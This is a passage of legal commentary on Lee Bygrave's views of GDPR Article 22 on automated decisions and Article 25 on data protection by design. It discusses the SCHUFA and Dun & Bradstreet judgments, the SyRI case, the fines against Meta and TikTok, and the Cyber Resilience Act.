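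In September 2017, Bygrave wrote that Article 22(1) "masquerades as a right" but is really a qualified prohibition. In the machine learning chapter, he described the idea of "a prohibition masquerading as a right" as a widespread perception and rejected it, without mentioning that he had held it. He now thought that the law as it stood gave people a right they could choose whether to exercise, although he conceded that a prohibition would have more effect on how organisations behave.

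Bygrave had good textual reasons for reading Article 22 as a right rather than a prohibition. Article 22(1) uses the word "right", and PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making* notes that he and others also relied on its place in the GDPR's chapter on data subjects' rights. Article 11 of the directive on data protection in law enforcement, which the EU adopted at the same time as the GDPR, expressly prohibits decisions of this kind, so the legislators could have written an express prohibition into the GDPR too. Europe's data protection authorities, through their joint Working Party, took the opposite view. They relied mainly on recital 71, which describes when such decisions "should be allowed" and so implies that otherwise they are not.

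### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

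The judges held that it was, as long as the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They read "decision" broadly and accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank that made the decision could not explain the score because it did not know how it was calculated.

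In 2000 Bygrave had argued for a similarly broad reading, under which calling something advice would not exempt it from the rule. But he had also required that a decision have some binding effect on whoever made it. SCHUFA's score mattered because of how the banks used it and did not bind SCHUFA itself, so the court went further than Bygrave had.

The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the rule by adding a human at the end. Mendoza and Bygrave had noted that a committee of the European Parliament wanted the rule to cover profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and that the final text kept only "solely". The court did not add "predominantly" back, but it treated the scoring itself, which is fully automated, as the decision. The rule therefore covers many cases where a person formally decides but a machine predominantly determines the result. Earlier courts had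 tended to find that the rule did not apply because a human was involved. A Dutch court did so in 2020 over a psychological questionnaire for gun licence applicants, and an Austrian court did so over software that rated jobseekers' prospects.

The Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" that individuals do not need to invoke. Bygrave held this view in 2017 but later gave it up. The judges dealt with the point in a few lines and did not answer the arguments based on the article's place in the GDPR or the contrast with the law enforcement directive. Bygrave's later position is still a respectable reading of the text, but it is now wrong as a statement of the law.

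The judgment also strengthened the safeguards that apply when a statute authorises the decision. Bygrave had written that such a statute "might well" have to allow for human review. The court held that it must provide at least human intervention, a chance to be heard and a right to challenge the decision.

### The right to an explanation

Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding, and Article 22 omits those words. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, concluded that people had only a "right to be informed". On this view, a bank must give applicants limited information about how its system works, but it need not explain why the system rejected a particular applicant.

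In 2017 Bygrave called it uncertain whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In the machine learning chapter, he argues that the right exists and follows from the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved, the principle of fair and transparent processing, and the right to contest a decision. The right to contest is probably his best argument. An applicant who does not know why the bank refused a loan can hardly show that the decision was wrong, so a fair right to contest has to include reasons. He had made a related point in 2000 about Article 12 of the 1995 Directive, which already gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions. He argued that a controller can explain only what it understands, so it would have to document which categories of data the system used and what part each played.

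The Court of Justice ruled on the issue on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer's credit as too poor. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give meaningful information about the logic involved, and the parties then disagreed about what it still had to disclose.

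The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed explanations of this kind in a 2018 article with Chris Russell, to help people without revealing how the algorithm works.

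The result favours Bygrave, as does much of the reasoning, because the judges tied the explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22 does not itself state a right to an explanation.

The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a controller that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law may not rule out access in advance. This is close to Bygrave's own view that neither interest may completely override the other. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé had made the stronger argument that EU law gives the data subject's understanding priority over commercial secrecy.

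An explanation may still be of limited use. Bygrave cites work by Maja Brkan and Grégory Bonnet showing that the available methods tend to serve non-experts poorly. He also accepts Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's point that people badly affected by an algorithm often want a different decision more than an explanation.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would replace the opening of Article 22, which states a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with a list of the situations in which an organisation may make them. The three situations would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

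At present, a loan applicant can argue that full automation is not "necessary" for the contract because a loan officer could assess the application. That argument would fail under the proposed wording. The applicant would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result, but only after the automated decision. The new wording would also make Bygrave's later reading of Article 22(1) even harder to defend, because a list of permitted cases implies that other cases are forbidden.

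The change can become law only when the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, and until then the 2016 wording applies.

### SyRI and the "grey box"

Bygrave ends the machine learning chapter by doubting whether Article 22 will matter much in the long run. Authorities and courts can often reach the same result through general rules on fairness and proportionality, without deciding whether there was a "decision" or whether it was "solely" automated. Norway's data protection authority took a similar approach in August 2020, when it issued a draft decision against the International Baccalaureate Organization. The organisation had used an undisclosed profiling algorithm to set final grades for students who could not sit exams during the pandemic, and the authority found this unfair under Article 5.

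His main example is SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting tax and social security fraud. It combined records from different agencies and produced reports flagging people as worth investigating. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges held that a state that pioneers intrusive technology has a "special responsibility" to strike a fair balance. They found that the Dutch state had not done so because SyRI processed large amounts of many kinds of data, the public could learn little about how it worked, and review was inadequate. The secrecy also made it harder for the state to show that the system was proportionate. The court declined to say definitively whether Article 22 applied. The government did not appeal and scrapped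 the system.

Bygrave sees a risk in this route because weighing interests is a loose method, and its results can be hard to predict or follow. A court that strikes down an opaque algorithm after a vague balancing exercise may replace a black box with what he calls a "grey box". He therefore wants courts and authorities to explain carefully how they apply general principles, to protect the same cognitive sovereignty that opaque algorithms threaten. He also expects Article 22 to remain useful for making those principles more concrete.

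The SCHUFA ruling makes Article 22 look stronger than Bygrave's doubt suggested, because it removed some of the obstacles he had in mind. A SyRI report could now count as a decision if officials relied on it heavily enough and it seriously affected the person. But legislation authorised SyRI, and Article 22 allows automated decisions under a statute with suitable safeguards. Someone still has to judge whether such a statute goes too far, and the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that it must also respect the general principles in Article 5. Article 22 therefore depends, for systems approved by a legislature, on the principles that Bygrave thought might displace it.

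## Building data protection into systems: Article 25

Article 25 of the GDPR applies earlier than Article 22, which mostly helps people after a program has made a decision about them. It requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the planning stage and to limit the use of data by default. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, Bygrave (2017) ranked the article among the most innovative and ambitious parts of the EU's reform, but expected its flaws to limit its effect on how people develop information systems.

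### Rules written into code

The idea behind Article 25 is that the design of a system can shape conduct more effectively than a statute or a contract. Some bank clerks will look up their neighbours' repayment records even if the bank forbids it, but they can't if the system opens only the files of customers they are serving. The American legal scholars Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig popularised this idea in the late 1990s, Reidenberg as "Lex Informatica" and Lessig as "West Coast Code". Building a rule into a system also applies it in advance, so legislators have less catching up to do when technology changes.

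Article 25 grew out of two policy movements. The older promoted privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption. The other was "privacy by design", which Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, set out in seven principles in 2009. It covers business strategy and office routines as well as software. The world's data protection commissioners endorsed it in 2010, and the US Federal Trade Commission promoted similar ideas in its settlements with companies. Article 25 had less precedent in European legislation. The 1995 Directive mentioned system design mainly in connection with security, and the nearest national equivalent was a German rule that systems should aim to process as little personal data as possible.

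Cavoukian claimed that her principles "significantly raise the bar" above existing law. Bygrave doubts that this makes them stricter than Article 25, because the laws she probably had in mind, especially American ones, require less than the GDPR does. He therefore warns against treating "privacy by design" and "data protection by design" as the same thing.

### By design and by default

Article 25(1) contains the duty of data protection "by design", which requires a controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the core principles into effect. A bank might replace customers' names with codes before its analysts study repayment records, and train the analysts not to work out who is who. The duty applies when the controller is choosing how to process data and during the processing itself. Unlike the duty to carry out an impact assessment, it applies even when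 the risk is low. But the duty is heavily qualified, because the controller may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risks to people.

The duty "by default" in Article 25(2) is narrower and stricter. The controller's default settings must limit processing to the data necessary for each purpose. This applies to how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A social network, for example, may let users make their profiles public, but it may not make them public by default. Bygrave sums this up as keeping data "lean and locked up". He reads Article 25(1) as largely about following a sound process, and Article 25(2) as requiring a result, apparently without qualification. However, Article 25(2) also refers to "appropriate" measures, which leaves some room for judgment.

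Both duties bind only controllers. The European Parliament wanted to bind processors too, but the final text reaches them indirectly, by requiring controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Recital 78 states only that producers of software and devices "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. If a bank buys its loan software from a firm that never handles customers' data, Article 25 puts no duty on that firm, even though it made most of the design decisions.

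### The nurse's medical records

Bygrave argues that duties of this kind may have constitutional rank in the EU. He starts with the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *I v. Finland* (2008). The applicant, a nurse with HIV, was treated at the hospital where she worked. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. At the time, hospital staff had free access to the patient register, which included diagnoses. For each file, the system showed only which departments had made the last five consultations, not which people, and it deleted even that information once the file went back to the archives. The Finnish courts found no firm evidence that anyone had read her record unlawfully, so she lost her claim for compensation and had to pay the other side's legal costs.

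The judges in Strasbourg held unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The chance to sue for damages afterwards did not protect her enough. She was entitled to "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access". The court awarded her €8,000 for the harm, plus costs.

From this judgment Bygrave reasons as follows:

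- A state's duties under Article 8 of the Convention include design measures, at least to keep health data confidential.
- Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope. The Court of Justice has held that the Charter's right to private life corresponds to Article 8.
- The Charter's separate right to data protection can hardly demand less. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice strongly implied that the essence of this right requires technical and organisational measures against abuse and unlawful access.
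- There is little reason to confine the requirement to health data or to confidentiality. It could, for example, extend to data minimisation.

If he is right, courts may have to read Article 25 more strictly than its qualified wording suggests.

The last step is the weakest. The Strasbourg judges stressed the sensitivity of health data, especially HIV status, and called it "decisive" that the hospital had broken a Finnish statute that already required it to secure its records. The judgment may therefore establish little more than that a state must make its public hospitals obey its own law on highly sensitive data, and Strasbourg case law can't add more to the Charter than the court decided. *Digital Rights Ireland* helps Bygrave extend his argument beyond health data, since it concerned records of phone and internet use, but the passage he relies on is about security. Neither judgment gives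 much support to a constitutional duty to design systems that collect less data.

Even on security, the Strasbourg court's wording goes too far. A full log would have discouraged the nurse's colleagues from reading her file, but it would not have made it impossible. Bygrave later accepted this and now reads the judgment as requiring the best reasonable effort.

### Why Bygrave expected little

Bygrave first criticizes Article 25 as vague and complex. He compares its legal language to encryption because people without training in this area of law, including most engineers, can't decipher it. The article requires measures to be "appropriate" and "effective", but an engineer can't tell from it whether a log of the last five consultations is good enough. In 2017 there was also little clear official guidance.

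Bygrave also thought that Article 25(1) gave controllers weak incentives to comply. He expected authorities to find it hard to impose stiff penalties, because the obligations are so general and concern process. The rewards for compliance are indirect. Good design may reduce a fine for another violation, spare a controller from telling people about a data leak, or help justify using existing data for a new purpose.

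The duty also doesn't apply to many of the people who design systems. The Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium develop basic technical standards for the internet and the web, which affect the processing of huge amounts of personal data every day. But neither body decides why or how a particular organisation processes anyone's data, so neither is a controller. The duty begins only when a controller chooses its means of processing, and by then someone else may have designed and built the device it uses.

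The GDPR relies on controllers to make up for this by demanding better products from their suppliers. Bygrave doubted that they could. The market for privacy-protecting products was not yet thriving, and many controllers lacked the market power to change that. Powerful organisations also had reasons to resist such products, as when law enforcement agencies sought access to encrypted data or Google tried to hinder products that block online advertisements. This makes the gap in coverage more serious, because the market gives designers whom the law does not bind little reason to change.

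Bygrave still saw a use for the article as a "weighty conversation-starter" between authorities and privacy advocates on one side and controllers, processors and engineers on the other. He agreed with the Dutch scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes that its real value is in making controllers keep privacy in mind when they specify a system, and he thought the detailed guidance would have to come from elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence of a general rule, but it is hard to reconcile with his first criticism, because engineers will struggle to join a conversation that starts from a text they can't understand.

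### Guidance and fines

The European Data Protection Board issued some guidance in October 2020, in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*. The Board says that measures must work and that controllers must be able to show this, for example by tracking complaints or how quickly they answer requests. Cost can influence which measure a controller chooses, but it doesn't excuse a breach of the principles. A controller that buys standard software must switch off any function for which it has no legal basis. Old systems must meet the same standard as new ones, and a controller that can't adapt a system must stop using it for personal data.

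The guidelines also give examples. In one, a company extracts patient records for quality checks, limits access to the single department that needs them and monitors that access automatically. The Finnish hospital failed to take roughly these precautions over access. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 4/2019*, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) welcomed the draft as a helpful step with useful examples. All this weakens Bygrave's complaint about vagueness, although the examples are not binding and controllers must still judge each case. The guidelines do less to close the gap in coverage. The EDPB tells controllers not to choose suppliers whose systems prevent compliance, but this again relies on the buying power that Bygrave thought many controllers lacked.

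His prediction about penalties has proved less accurate. The GDPR caps fines for breaching Article 25 at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum for breaching the core principles, but it still allows a heavy fine for a very large company. In November 2022, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022) fined Meta €265 million solely for infringing Articles 25(1) and 25(2). The case concerned search and contact-import tools on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The inquiry followed the discovery of data from 533 million Facebook accounts on a hacking forum, according to ITPro's *“Unacceptable” data scraping lands Meta a £228m data protection fine*.

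A second case against Meta shows more clearly how a design can fail. Facebook's "View As" feature let users see their own page as another person would see it. If they also opened a birthday-greeting tool and a video uploader, the uploader generated a digital key to that other person's account. In September 2018 attackers used scripts to repeat this process from one account to the next, and within two weeks they could log in to about 29 million accounts. The Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million in December 2024. Of this, €130 million was for violating Article 25(1), €110 million was for violating Article 25(2), and the rest was for poor reporting and documentation of the data breach.

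The Data Protection Commission (2023) fined TikTok €345 million over its treatment of children's data in the second half of 2020. Article 25 was only part of the case, which involved eight infringed provisions, so the whole sum can't count as an Article 25 fine. The Law Society of Ireland's *Watchdog hands TikTok fine of €345 million* (2023) reports a finding that TikTok had set children's profiles to public by default, which falls directly under Article 25's rule on defaults.

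These decisions show that Bygrave was too pessimistic about heavy penalties, even under Article 25(1). But his reason still has some force. Both Meta cases followed a known exposure of data, so the authority could work backwards from the harm to the design. Anyone opening a child's TikTok profile could see that it was public. But when the authority assessed how TikTok checked ages, it proposed to find that the company had complied with Article 25. Italy's authority objected, but the EDPB did not order a change on that point. It remains hard to judge whether a process was good enough when there is no obvious failure. The fines also came late for a rule meant to prevent harm. In the "View As" case, the fine came more than six years after the breach.

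The Court of Justice of the European Union has since required design measures more directly, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). The case began with a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, which used a woman's photographs and telephone number to offer sexual services. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the marketplace was a controller of the data in its users' advertisements. It must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent, unless another exception applies. It must also take measures against unlawful copying.

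This is, in substance, data protection by design. The broad reading of "controller" also subjects more companies that design online services to the GDPR's duties, although Woods (2025) notes that some commentators question how far the judgment applies to other situations. That reading does not cover standards bodies, which publish technical specifications and don't run marketplaces.

### Security by design and the Cyber Resilience Act

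Bygrave's later work turns to "security by design", which means planning a system's security before building it. In a conference talk, *Security by Design*, Bygrave (2021) traced the idea in EU policy to a 2013 cybersecurity strategy and noted that the OECD had adopted a similar principle in 2002. Bygrave also described "a market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's phrase for a market in which buyers can't judge quality. Shoppers can't tell whether a cheap webcam is secure, so they won't pay extra for security, and manufacturers have little reason to spend money on it. Bygrave concluded that the market will not deliver security without legislation.

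He also argues that security by design is already a binding principle of EU law where personal data are involved, again relying on *I v Finland*. The judgment supports this argument better than it supported his argument about Article 25 as a whole, because it was about security. According to the University of Oslo's summary of a 2022 lecture, he regards design rules as a sensible response to laws that have little practical effect, but no "silver bullet", since real design work is complicated and the people involved often communicate badly. He has also warned that the idea could lose legitimacy if governments or companies use it to serve their own interests at the expense of civil liberties or consumers.

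Security legislation appealed to Bygrave partly because it could bind the designers whom Article 25 misses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, binds manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU, even if they never handle a customer's data. They must design their products to be secure, deal with vulnerabilities and supply secure default settings. *“By design” principles considered harmful* gives the example of a firewall, which should block everything at first and then allow only what the user needs. Despite its name, the act does not put recovery from attacks ahead of preventing them. This matches Bygrave's view in *Cyber Resilience versus Cybersecurity as Legal Aspiration* (2022) that resilience should not take priority over security.

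The act also requires products to process only the data, personal or otherwise, that they need for their intended purpose. A webcam maker will therefore have a binding duty, whereas the GDPR offered only encouragement. Most duties in the act as adopted apply from December 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

The act fills much of the gap that Bygrave identified in 2017, but only for security and data minimisation. It does not require manufacturers to build in fairness, accuracy or purpose limitation. A webcam could meet every security requirement and still make it easy for the company that runs the video service to reuse recordings for advertising. The GDPR would apply to that company, but not to a separate manufacturer that had designed the camera with this use in mind. Cars fall largely outside the act because they have their own security rules, although "smart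 car" technology was one of Bygrave's examples. The Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium are also outside it because they write standards and do not sell products. The act may still influence them indirectly, because manufacturers liable for insecure products have a reason to press for safer standards and employ many of the engineers who write internet standards.
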